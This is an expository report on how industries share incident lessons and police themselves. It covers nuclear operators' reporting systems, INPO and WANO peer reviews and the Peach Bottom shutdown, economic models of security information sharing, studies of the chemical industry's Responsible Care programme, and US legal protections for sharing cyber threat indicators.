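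INPO uses the indicator mainly to decide what to investigate. Scrams at American plants increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows. INPO analyzed the equipment involved and singled out four systems, including the turbine generators, the main transformers and the water supply for making steam. Individual plants could not make some of the fixes alone, so their head offices and suppliers had to act too.

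### The governments' channel

Governments have their own exchange, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), set it up in 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident. The IAEA opened the system to its members with nuclear power programmes in 1983, and the two agencies now run it together.

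| | INPO and WANO | International Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Plant operators | A co-ordinator appointed by each country |
| Duty to report | A condition of membership | None; countries take part voluntarily |
| Who reads the reports | Mainly member companies | Regulators, operators and their technical advisers, with passwords |
| What the public sees | Descriptions of the programmes and some overall results | A summary covering about three years at a time |
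| Who checks that plants act | Reviewers from INPO or WANO | Each country decides |

*Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (NEA and IAEA, 2020) describes a system for sharing incident reports that had 35 participating countries at the time of publication. A national co-ordinator reports an event if they consider it of international interest. If the matter is urgent, a short preliminary report can go out within a month. The main report describes what happened, the causes if known, and the corrective action. Search terms in each report help users find similar events, and the system emails users when a new report arrives.

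The system holds more than 4,300 reports and gains about 80 a year, just over two per country. The annual number peaked at 231 in 1985 and was 77 in 2018. These counts depend heavily on what each co-ordinator thinks is worth sending, so the fall does not necessarily mean that plants became safer or that interest declined. The NEA and IAEA warn that the counts do not measure safety. The number of reports a country sends has often been out of proportion to its number of plants. The textbook *Nuclear Safety*, excerpted by GlobalSpec, attributes this to problems in how countries organise their reporting.

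The agencies keep the full reports confidential to encourage frankness, but they publish summaries. About 62 percent of the 246 reports from 2015 to 2017 involved human performance. Some of these suggested that experienced maintenance workers rely less on written procedures and make up for small mistakes in them, while newer workers follow the procedures more closely and make errors as a result. A plant might therefore not notice the mistakes in its procedures until its experienced workers had retired.

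Co-ordinators also meet every year. NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* describes an autumn 2025 meeting that drew 35 participants from 23 countries, the European Commission and the IAEA, and included more than 20 presentations on recent events. Each country handles any follow-up itself. In Germany, for example, a technical organisation working for the regulator studies whether each lesson applies to German plants and, if so, writes recommendations, according to the IAEA's *Report on Safety Lessons Learned from Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences Worldwide*.

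Similar events still recur. The NEA and IAEA found that some reports from 2015 to 2017 described events much like those of earlier years, apparently because plants had not always carried out corrective actions properly. Dian Zahradka, an IAEA safety officer, said the agency's inspection teams had identified too little use of operating experience as a root cause of a number of significant events. Regulators can neglect operating experience too. In an August 2025 audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the American regulator had outdated guidance on operating experience and no process for assessing whether its programme worked. The auditors looked in particular at how the NRC handles failures of emergency diesel generators, and warned that it could be missing opportunities to address problems plants had reported.

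## How do nuclear operators inspect and discipline one another?

INPO and WANO send experienced staff from other operators to inspect a company's plants, and tell its chief executive what is wrong. They cannot fine the company or close a reactor, so they rely heavily on peer pressure from other companies. In the United States, a poor inspection result can also raise a plant's insurance premium, and the NRC can shut the plant if it becomes unsafe.

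### Three weeks at a plant

WANO began its peer reviews in 1991 and modelled them on INPO's. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes how the reviews work, partly from discussions with WANO's staff. A team has a leader, an assistant leader and two reviewers for each subject, such as operations, maintenance or radiation protection. A full review covers ten subjects. The reviewers come from other nuclear plants and receive only their direct costs, so WANO depends on their employers' goodwill.

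Before a review, WANO staff visit the plant, and the plant prepares an information package for each reviewer. The review takes about three weeks. Reviewers spend the first week training and getting to know the plant. In the second week, they mostly watch people work and compare what they see with WANO's performance objectives and criteria, which set out what WANO regards as best practice.

Suppose a reviewer at the plant with the faulty diesel generator sees a mechanic fit a new part without inspecting it. The reviewer writes down what happened, without criticising the mechanic, and checks the facts with the plant's staff. At that day's team meeting, the other reviewers ask "so what?" One missed inspection may mean little, but if several reviewers have seen staff skip inspections, the team has evidence of a wider problem. In the third week, the reviewers combine related observations into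 findings and recommendations.

The team leader then takes three to five weeks to finish the report and presents it at a private exit meeting with the company's chief executive and the station manager. In 2003, a follow-up visit usually came 12 to 18 months after the review. WANO now schedules it two years after the review.

Wahlström and colleagues found that the same problems kept turning up in successive reviews, so a plant can evidently accept an accurate report and still change little. They suggested that some findings were too abstract to guide everyday work, that others reflected dilemmas with no good solution, and that some plants were too busy with urgent tasks to act on the findings. WANO's staff recognised the difficulty but did not clearly know how to solve it.

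INPO's inspection teams have about 20 members, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. About a third are permanent inspectors and a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest join for a single inspection and cannot come from the company that owns the plant. An inspection takes five or six weeks, including two at the site, and inspectors watch control room crews in a simulator. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

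### Head offices and new reactors

Some of a plant's problems start at its owner's headquarters, and a team that visits only the plant may miss them. WANO therefore also runs corporate peer reviews, which examine how decisions at headquarters affect safety across the company.

Members must also host a review before they start a new reactor. According to WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), this happens one or two months before the first fuel is loaded, after tests that run the plant's systems hot but without fuel. Reviewers can observe little normal operation at that stage, so they study plans, procedures and training and concentrate on the safety systems. They also observe operating crews in a simulator. WANO's example of a serious gap is a station with no programme for controlling the chain reaction, known as reactivity management.

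WANO says operators should fix any safety-threatening gap before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. A month or two leaves little time to write a missing programme and train people to use it, so some reviewers visit earlier, during construction and testing. The operator and its national regulator still decide whether to load fuel.

### INPO's ratings

INPO gives each site an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. At its annual conference, INPO's president gathers the members' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1. The Deepwater Horizon commission, which reported these details, found that the meeting put poor performers under strong pressure. Other chief executives run similar plants, so they can recognise a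 weak excuse. They can also lend staff to a plant in difficulty.

INPO's grades separate plants more finely than the NRC's public ratings do. Around 2010, about 40 percent of INPO's grades were 1s, 40 to 50 percent were 2s, and 10 to 15 percent were 3s or 4s. The NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The figures are from different years, and the NRC checks whether plants comply with federal rules, while INPO compares them with a higher standard. A chief executive whose plant gets a 3 learns that most other plants did better, which the NRC's rating would probably not show.

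The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. It has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. INPO's grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them against plants' later records.

### Insurance, training and membership

American nuclear companies insure their own sites against property damage, decontamination costs and interruptions to power production through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer. NEIL charges lower premiums to sites with the best INPO grades. The Deepwater Horizon commission called this a tremendous financial incentive but gave no amounts, so it is hard to say how premiums compare with the cost of fixing a plant. Members of a mutual insurer also share one another's losses, so they have a financial reason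 to want the weakest plants to improve.

In 2011, NEIL's staff could look at the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. According to INPO's section of the NRC national report, dated January 2025, NEIL's members have authorised INPO to give NEIL copies of the evaluation reports themselves. NEIL also requires the companies it insures to stay active in INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. The commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending cover for any company that left INPO.

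INPO also has power over training, which Three Mile Island showed to be very important. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit a plant's training programmes, and it can put them on probation or withdraw their accreditation. NRC staff may observe the board's sessions.

If a company does not respond to INPO, has persistently poor results or loses its accreditation, INPO's policy is for its chief executive to raise the matter first with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. The threat is serious because suspension would put the company's insurance in doubt, but suspension could also cut INPO off from a plant that badly needs its help.

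### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest known test was Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania with two working reactors. Its operator, Philadelphia Electric, resisted INPO's criticism for about three years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the dispute in a letter of 11 January 1988 to Robert Harrison, chairman of a special committee of the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC, so the public can now read about a process that INPO normally keeps private. The account is Pate's, but Austin disputed little of it in his covering letter.

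In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at the plant. Supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and plant managers thought headquarters might overrule them if they enforced higher standards. INPO reported this to the company's top executives. It inspected again a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant its lowest grade, a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". Management was so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent another letter.

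In March 1986 the plant's operators mishandled the control rods. Philadelphia Electric had not trained them on similar mistakes made earlier at other plants. The NRC criticised the company's management that June and fined it $200,000 over the control rods, according to a chronology of the plant by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In October INPO found some improvement and raised the plant's grade to a 4. In November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately to express concern.

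In late 1986 the Philadelphia Electric Company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operating crews and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported that operators were sleeping on shift, first to the company's management and, when that failed, to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut both reactors. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run them safely.

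The Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate, who had reason to credit INPO, instead attributed the shutdown to reports of sleeping operators and said that the General Electric engineers had told the NRC about the operators' conduct. His chronology includes several INPO warnings about the crews and their supervision, but it does not mention anyone sleeping until it reaches the shutdown. INPO seems to have correctly identified the plant's management problems but missed the most alarming result, operators sleeping, which an inspection team that gives notice and stays for two weeks is unlikely to see.

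After the shutdown, management still believed the trouble lay at the plant. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel that INPO had formed, at Everett's request, to advise on it. Pate told the board committee that any improvements were unlikely to last because headquarters had not changed. On 14 September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, publicly rebuked the executives. A spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had heard Zech give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

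INPO inspected the plant again that month and returned its rating to 5. At a meeting in October, Everett asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In early December INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation of the sleeping. The company refused at first, but agreed after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. Witnesses interviewed for the investigation described operators playing video games and having rubber band fights in the control room, and at least one reported a time when everyone in the room was asleep. Management had told INPO about some of this, but the interviews suggested that the misconduct was more serious and widespread than management had admitted.

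In his January letter, Pate called the situation an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation". He wrote that the company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at headquarters to account. He did not think moving the same managers into new positions would help. He asked for copies to go to every director, NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's senior management. Criticism in an exit meeting normally stays between INPO and a plant's own managers, but these copies would put it before almost everyone who had power over them.

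Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but also wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility. He resigned on 3 February, and Everett retired on 13 April, according to Three Mile Island Alert. The new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, told the NRC that the shutdown order had been necessary, as the agency's *Meeting Summary* (1988) records. In August the NRC fined the company $1.25 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, and the company decided not to contest it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The NRC voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million.

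### Would peer pressure have worked without the regulator?

INPO's pressure probably would not have worked at Peach Bottom without the NRC. INPO had been warning the company for more than two years when the NRC stepped in, and the plant had kept running for over a year after its first rating of 5. A 5 evidently did not trigger a shutdown in 1986, although the Deepwater Horizon commission wrote in 2011 that it does. The NRC's order made further resistance expensive. By October 1987 the company was paying about $5 million a month for replacement electricity, which gave its directors a strong reason to listen to Pate.

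The regulator also struggled to get the company to change. Its criticism, its 1986 fine and its chairman's private meeting with Everett were not enough, and even the shutdown took a year to work. In a later assessment, the NRC found that the company's first response to the shutdown order had not acknowledged the depth of its problems. The company gave a comprehensive response only in April 1988, after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations".

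INPO could give the directors three years of detailed evidence that their own executives were the main problem. Austin resigned about three weeks after Pate wrote, which suggests that the evidence mattered. But the NRC had also rejected the company's attempt to blame the plant alone, and Pennsylvania's governor had petitioned for public hearings on the company's management. We can't know how much INPO's letter would have achieved without these actions.

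One case is also a poor guide to how often private pressure is enough. Outsiders heard about Peach Bottom because private pressure failed, but they never hear about a chief executive who is embarrassed by a rating of 4 and quietly fixes the plant. The case may have made INPO's later warnings more effective, since every chief executive in the industry knew two colleagues had lost their jobs. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, Peach Bottom became a symbol of INPO's power.

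The political scientist Joseph Rees is more optimistic about self-regulation in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He says each utility operated in isolation before Three Mile Island, and he finds the success of the nuclear industry's self-regulation after the accident surprising. To him, it suggests that "communitarian" action, in which an industry holds its members to shared standards, can work. Peach Bottom supports part of his argument, because executives from other companies sided with INPO against a fellow utility. They served on the advisory panel and told Everett and Austin in person that headquarters shared the blame.

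The commission drew on Rees's work but concluded that self-policing could only supplement government oversight. It cited a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The comparison is loose because the banks had no equivalent of INPO's visiting inspectors, but at Peach Bottom even good inspectors needed someone with the power to shut down the reactors.

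### WANO's weaker hold

WANO took over INPO's method of inspection without most of what makes an American company act on the results.

| | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator in the background | The NRC | A different one in each country |
| Full review of a plant | About every two years | Every four years, with a follow-up after two |
| Grade | 1 to 5, which all members' chief executives see | A number, which goes to the member's chief executive |
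| Effect on insurance | Helps set NEIL's premiums | None that WANO mentions in describing its reviews |
| Pressure on a company that resists | Its peers, its board, its insurer and possible suspension | Mainly its peers |

INPO will make sure the NRC learns of an unreported breach. WANO, however, keeps its reports confidential, and its 2025 guideline leaves it to the operator to share the results of a pre-startup review with a regulator. A stubborn company might therefore face a strict national regulator that doesn't know what WANO found, or a weak one that would do little about the findings.

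WANO tried to strengthen its oversight of its members after the disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. It set up a commission to examine its own shortcomings, and in October its members unanimously backed the commission's recommendations. WANO decided to review each plant every four years instead of every six, to review every member's headquarters and to give its London office more control over the regional centres' programmes. Reviewers also began to examine emergency preparedness.

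After Fukushima, WANO also introduced an assessment that gives chief executives a number showing how they compare with the rest of the industry. In 2003 Wahlström and colleagues had advised WANO to avoid anything that people might interpret as a ranking of plants. Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, described the assessment to Nuclear Engineering International in 2016 as a way to make members more accountable.

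WANO turned the recommendations into 12 projects. In 2015 it closed ten of them, saying they had "significantly progressed", and was still carrying out the other two. Prozesky said every member was on schedule to have a corporate review by the end of 2017. In the public description of its reviews, WANO says it has "moved towards" the four-year cycle but gives no figure for completed corporate reviews. The reforms were clearly real, but it is less clear how completely WANO carried them out. Its timetables have slipped before. In 2003 Wahlström and colleagues reported that WANO expected to have reviewed every operating plant by 2005, but WANO did not announce that it had reached that milestone until 2010.

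The most delicate reform concerned plant design. Before Fukushima, WANO's reviews did not cover a plant's design basis, meaning the extreme conditions, such as floods and earthquakes, that its designers planned for. Reviewers now look at how the operator manages its design basis, which Prozesky thought gave WANO a better chance of spotting problems like those at Fukushima. But reviewers do not recommend or require changes to the design. If a team doubted that a sea wall was high enough, the operator and its national regulator would still have to decide whether to raise it.

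## Why would a company tell its rivals about its failures?

The ISACs and the nuclear operators' associations all depend on companies telling competitors things they could have kept to themselves. Sharing takes staff time and legal advice and may embarrass the company, while most of the benefit goes to others. The company could instead stay silent and use what the others share, which economists call free riding.

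### Five firms with one lesson each

Suppose five firms have each learned one lesson from a failure. Sharing a lesson costs a firm $3 million and is worth $1 million to each of the other four. If all five share, each spends $3 million and receives lessons worth $4 million, so each gains $1 million. But a firm can receive the others' lessons without sharing its own, so withholding leaves it $3 million better off whatever the others do. If all five firms reason this way, nobody shares and they all miss out on the $1 million gain.

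Different rules can change the result. The table shows what one firm gains, in millions of dollars, if the other four all share.

| Rule | If the firm shares | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 1 | 4 |
| Only contributors see the lessons | 1 | 0 |
| Anonymity cuts the cost of sharing from 3 to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Each withheld lesson costs every firm an expected 4, through an accident at a rival | 1 | 0 |

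Restricting access to contributors makes sharing worthwhile, because a silent firm loses the four lessons it would have received. E-ISAC's scheme for physical incidents works in a similar way on a small scale. But such a club is fragile. If one firm leaves, the other four only break even, and if two leave, the remaining three each lose 1 by staying. Starting a club is also hard, since the first firm to share gets nothing back. Somebody also has to check the contributions, or firms will hand in worthless ones that do them no harm. And the rule shuts out small companies that have nothing to offer yet, though they may need the warnings most.

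Anonymity makes sharing less harmful to a firm, but in the example a silent firm still does 2 better than one that shares. The temptation to stay silent would disappear only if sharing did the firm no harm. Anonymity can also hide free riders. That may be why FS-ISAC's members, as Denise Anderson recalled, shared more once they could see who else was contributing. Anonymity works better when combined with restricted access. If the harm from sharing is 2, a contributors-only club can lose one firm and still leave each remaining member 1 better off.

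The last row assumes that one firm's accident hurts all the others. If each withheld lesson creates a 10 percent chance of an accident at a rival, and that accident would cost every firm 40 in lost customers and stricter regulation, a silent firm expects to lose 4. Sharing costs 3, so the firm is better off sharing even if nobody else does. At a 5 percent chance, the expected loss would be only 2, and the firm would keep quiet. It would have even more reason to keep quiet if a rival's accident brought it new customers.

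### A model in which nobody shares

The five firms cannot choose how much to spend on their own protection. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, added that choice in a model of two firms that belong to a body like an ISAC. Each firm tries to minimise its expected cost:

**Expected cost = (chance of a breach × loss from a breach) + security spending**

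In Gordon and colleagues' model, a firm's chance of a breach falls as it spends more on security. It also falls as its rival spends more, but only to the extent that the rival shares what it learns. Gordon and colleagues assume that a breach at one firm does not affect the other's profits. They acknowledge that if firms profited from each other's breaches, they would have an obvious reason to withhold information, but leave this out to study less obvious obstacles.

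In the simplest version of the model, shared information directly replaces some of a firm's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 on their own, and a rule forces each to share a quarter of what it knows. Each then spends 8, because that plus a quarter of the rival's 8 gives the same protection as 10 did before. Sharing saves each firm 2 but doesn't make either one safer.

Suppose the rule is only a promise, and one firm breaks it. Its rival receives nothing and goes back to spending 10. The firm that broke the promise still receives a quarter of that, 2.5, so it needs to spend only 7.5. That saves it another 0.5, even though sharing has no direct cost in this model. The rival has the same incentive to stop sharing, and once both have stopped, neither gains anything by starting again. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome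 is no sharing.

Even enforced sharing does not always make firms safer. In one of the paper's numerical examples, information from a rival halves a firm's chance of a breach at any given level of spending. The firm responds by cutting its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. Sharing makes the firm safer in another example, but an ISAC could save its members money without reducing the number of successful attacks.

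Gordon and colleagues propose charging each of two firms for the other's actual losses and paying each a fixed subsidy, so that each has a reason to protect both. The organisers would need to know how likely every member was to suffer a breach and how much it would lose, and no real ISAC knows this. Mutual insurance, like that of the American nuclear companies, creates a similar but cruder incentive. Gordon and colleagues also suggest basing membership fees on how much a company shares, but warn that badly designed rewards could encourage breaches.

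The paper cites a 2002 survey as evidence that sharing was rare. About 48 percent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it notified an ISAC. These results fit the model, but the first ISACs were only three years old, and many of the companies may not have belonged to one.

### A model in which competition helps

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful conclusion by including customers and prices. In its model, two firms sell similar but not identical products. They first decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices.

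Suppose two rival firms sell security software. When the first shares what it knows about a weakness, the second can charge more because its customers have more confidence in its product. That eases the pressure on the first firm to keep its own price low, so it can charge more too and recover part of what it gave away. But news of the first firm's failures could leak and drive customers to its rival. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that this risk is small when firms share little and large when they share everything, so in their model firms share some information but never all of it.

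Firms also share more when their products are more alike, because they would otherwise be drawn into a price war and so gain more from anything that softens competition. Larger firms share more because they earn the benefit on more sales. When one firm shares or invests more, the other does the same, whereas in the 2003 model it spends less.

The papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about customers. In Gordon and colleagues' model, shared information affects only a firm's security and its costs. Gal-Or and Ghose add an effect on demand, and their hopeful result depends on it. If sharing does not make customers more confident, firms in their model share nothing. Gal-Or and Ghose also found that free riding can return when security costs rise with sales. A firm that helps its rival then also lowers the rival's cost per sale, and the rival may use the saving to cut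 its prices.

Neither paper tests its assumptions against data from real ISACs. The effect on customers seems plausible for security software, which Gal-Or and Ghose use as an example, because corporate buyers look closely at security. It seems less plausible for a bank, whose customers never see the alerts it sends to FS-ISAC. The 2003 model's account of costs probably fits most ISAC members better, though it leaves out personal ties and professional loyalty. In both models, firms left to themselves share less than would be best for society.

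### One company's accident as everyone's problem

Neither model includes the damage an accident at one firm can do to its rivals, but that damage was a large part of the case for INPO. Its founding chairman said that after Three Mile Island each company with a nuclear licence was "a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from the same idea.

Outsiders often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, so they punish both. The US government, for example, could not establish which firms had filled toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. Researchers have found similar effects in share prices. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 competitors fell by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors shareholders lost more than those of the company making the recall.

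Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested the idea in the American chemical industry. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care to improve safety and environmental performance and win back public trust. Barnett and King examined whether accidents did more harm to other companies after Bhopal, and less after the programme began.

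They followed 735 firms with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000 and identified 92 accidents, excluding Bhopal, that killed or injured someone. For each accident, they compared other firms' share prices over the next five days with how they would normally have moved. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent, and after the programme began it was negligible.

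The increase after Bhopal may rest on few accidents, since only about 4 percent of the observations came from before it. Barnett and King checked whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the later fall and found no evidence that they did, but other changes around 1990 could have contributed. The study supports the view that companies share a reputation. It is weaker evidence on whether a loss of around 1 percent is enough to make them co-operate, and Barnett and King take no position on that. They think companies co-operated partly because they feared a larger disaster.

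After Responsible Care began, accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry, but members' shares were no better protected than non-members'. A chemical company could therefore benefit without joining. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, says the same is true of lobbying. She also notes that such codes appeared only in industries that the public or government distrusted.

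Large companies may join anyway because they have more to lose. In the five-firm example, a well-known company that expects to lose 4 from a rival's accident will share its lesson even if the four obscure companies, which each expect to lose 1, do not. The chemical industry's membership fits this pattern, since members in 1990 tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other firms. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, a 2006 paper by Michael Lenox, also found evidence that companies took part to sustain an institution that helped the whole industry, rather than to gain a benefit reserved for members.

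A shared reputation gives companies a reason to prevent one another's accidents, but also to manage public opinion. Barnett and King think Responsible Care worked mainly by changing public opinion. Members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and helped one another respond to emergencies, while the association spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King did not measure the effect of this outreach, so their explanation is an informed guess. If it is right, companies could protect themselves without making their plants safer.

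### Did Responsible Care change how members behaved?

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have, but not how much pollution to cut. Each company assessed itself every year, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

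King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members cut their pollution faster than other companies. They used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members during the programme's first seven years. Members generally owned more plants than other firms, and together they owned about a third of the total.

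King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. Without this adjustment, a large pesticide factory would look worse than a small soap factory however well its managers ran it. They counted a firm as improving if its plants' average score fell from one year to the next.

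Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was small, roughly a tenth of the typical variation in firms' yearly improvement, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this is a weak test because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Overall, the study seems to show no sign that membership made companies improve faster, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

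The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, and fell faster after 1990. But the acceleration came from non-members, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before.

King and Lenox suggest that some companies with poor records used their membership of the programme to deflect complaints from neighbours and regulators. They could then do as little as they liked, because nobody checked. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies two problems here besides free riding: adverse selection, where the worst performers are the keenest to join, and moral hazard, where members adopt the rules on paper and skip the work. An ISAC has similar weaknesses, since a company can join, mention its membership to customers and insurers, and never submit a report.

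### Can the programme be defended?

King and Lenox note that members may have looked worse than they were, either because they reported emissions more carefully than other companies or because they had already made the easy cuts, which would slow further progress. Members still did not improve faster after controlling for fixed differences between companies, which should remove any constant reporting bias. But too few companies changed their membership status for this result to be conclusive.

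Besides emissions, the programme's codes also covered emergency planning, transport and workers' safety, and members may have done better in those areas. Those results would be more relevant to incident sharing than routine pollution is. However, King and Lenox considered accidents too rare to be a useful measure of any one company's performance.

Barnett and King defend the programme differently, arguing that earlier researchers misunderstood its purpose. In their view, it protected the industry by improving communication, so slow progress on pollution did not make it a failure. This explains how both studies could be right, but it should reassure shareholders more than people living near the plants, because less damage to other companies' shares does not mean that fewer people were hurt.

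King and Lenox mention that Responsible Care might also have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to companies outside it and pushing them to clean up faster. But in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, both of which could have happened without the programme.

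In that article, the industry replied that the programme had changed. It had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added mandatory security rules, with outside auditors to verify compliance. Barnett and King report that new leaders later disciplined some members for lax behaviour, partly because of research suggesting that the programme had not reduced pollution. The trade journalist Nick Basta called the shift to mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable. The early results are therefore a poor guide to the later programme. But the industry added the outside checks that critics said were missing, which suggests that it too had found the voluntary version inadequate.

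King and Lenox propose that an industry programme needs "informed outsiders" who can find out how each member behaves and penalise those that fall short. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programmes draw on the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups. INPO has the NRC's backing. Its task was also easier because it has far fewer members than the chemical industry has companies, and regulation limited competition among them.

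One study of a pollution programme does not show that every club without penalties will fail. Responsible Care asked companies to change how they ran their plants, which is expensive. Sharing threat indicators is cheap, so even a weak sense of obligation may be enough. Companies have more reason to hide their own mistakes than to withhold threat indicators. An outside auditor can easily confirm that a company has a procedure for reporting failures, but would have to know about a failure already to notice that the company had not reported it.

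## What protects those who report?

Companies that share details of an attack or a mistake worry mainly that customers might sue them, competition authorities might object to rivals talking, regulators might punish them for what they admit, and journalists might publish it. In the United States, most of the legal protection for sharing threat indicators comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers a narrow range of technical information and expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Nuclear operators and pilots depend on different rules.

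### What the 2015 Act covers

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The U.S. Code (2020) defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as an attacker's scouting of a network, a weakness in a system, a way of defeating a security control, a trick that gets a legitimate user to let the attacker in, or the harm an incident caused or could cause. A defensive measure is anything applied to a computer system that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a filter that blocks a fake login page. Measures that damage or break into someone else's system without consent do not count, so a bank cannot claim protection for hacking its attackers back.

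In the phishing example, the address of the fake page and the attachment's fingerprint are clearly indicators. A description of the stolen passwords is also an indicator, as long as it doesn't identify their owners. The bank could probably also share that its help desk resets passwords without checking who is calling, because the definition of a weakness includes flaws in a "process, or procedure". A frank account of why managers had ignored the problem for two years would be much harder to fit into the Act's definitions. The Act therefore suits ISACs better than it would suit a body like INPO, whose reports are largely about management and training.

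Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is there and that has no direct connection with the threat. The U.S. Code lets it do this by reviewing the material or by using software. The bank would delete the name of the employee who clicked on the link, but could keep the address the email came from. Federal agencies must protect personal information too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress. According to a later GAO summary, the office reported in 2018 that all seven agencies responsible had written the privacy guidelines the Act requires.

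### Lawsuits

If someone sues a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the Act allows, the court must promptly dismiss the case. The same applies if someone sues the company for monitoring its own network for threats. The protection covers only these activities, so customers could still sue the bank for poor security if the phishing attack exposed their savings records.

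A mistaken alert is a harder case because the Act's text does not clearly settle whether it is protected. Suppose the bank wrongly lists the real payroll company's web address, other banks block it, and the payroll company loses business. The bank would argue that it shared an indicator in good faith. The payroll company could reply that a harmless address does not identify any threat, so the Act does not apply.

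When a company shares information with the government, its protection from lawsuits also generally depends on using the Department of Homeland Security's system, according to the U.S. Code. The system accepts indicators through an automated feed, a web form or email. There are exceptions when a company talks to its own regulator about a threat or follows up on an indicator it has already shared. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise describes the protection as stronger for information sent through the department's channels. A company that emails an FBI agent it knows may be acting lawfully, but the Act may not shield it from a lawsuit.

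Lawyers also worry about losing legal privilege, which keeps a company's communications with its lawyers out of court. Under the Act, giving indicators to the federal government does not waive privilege or trade secret protection. The Act has no matching provision for information that a company sends only to its ISAC, so a careful lawyer would keep the company's legal analysis out of an ISAC submission.

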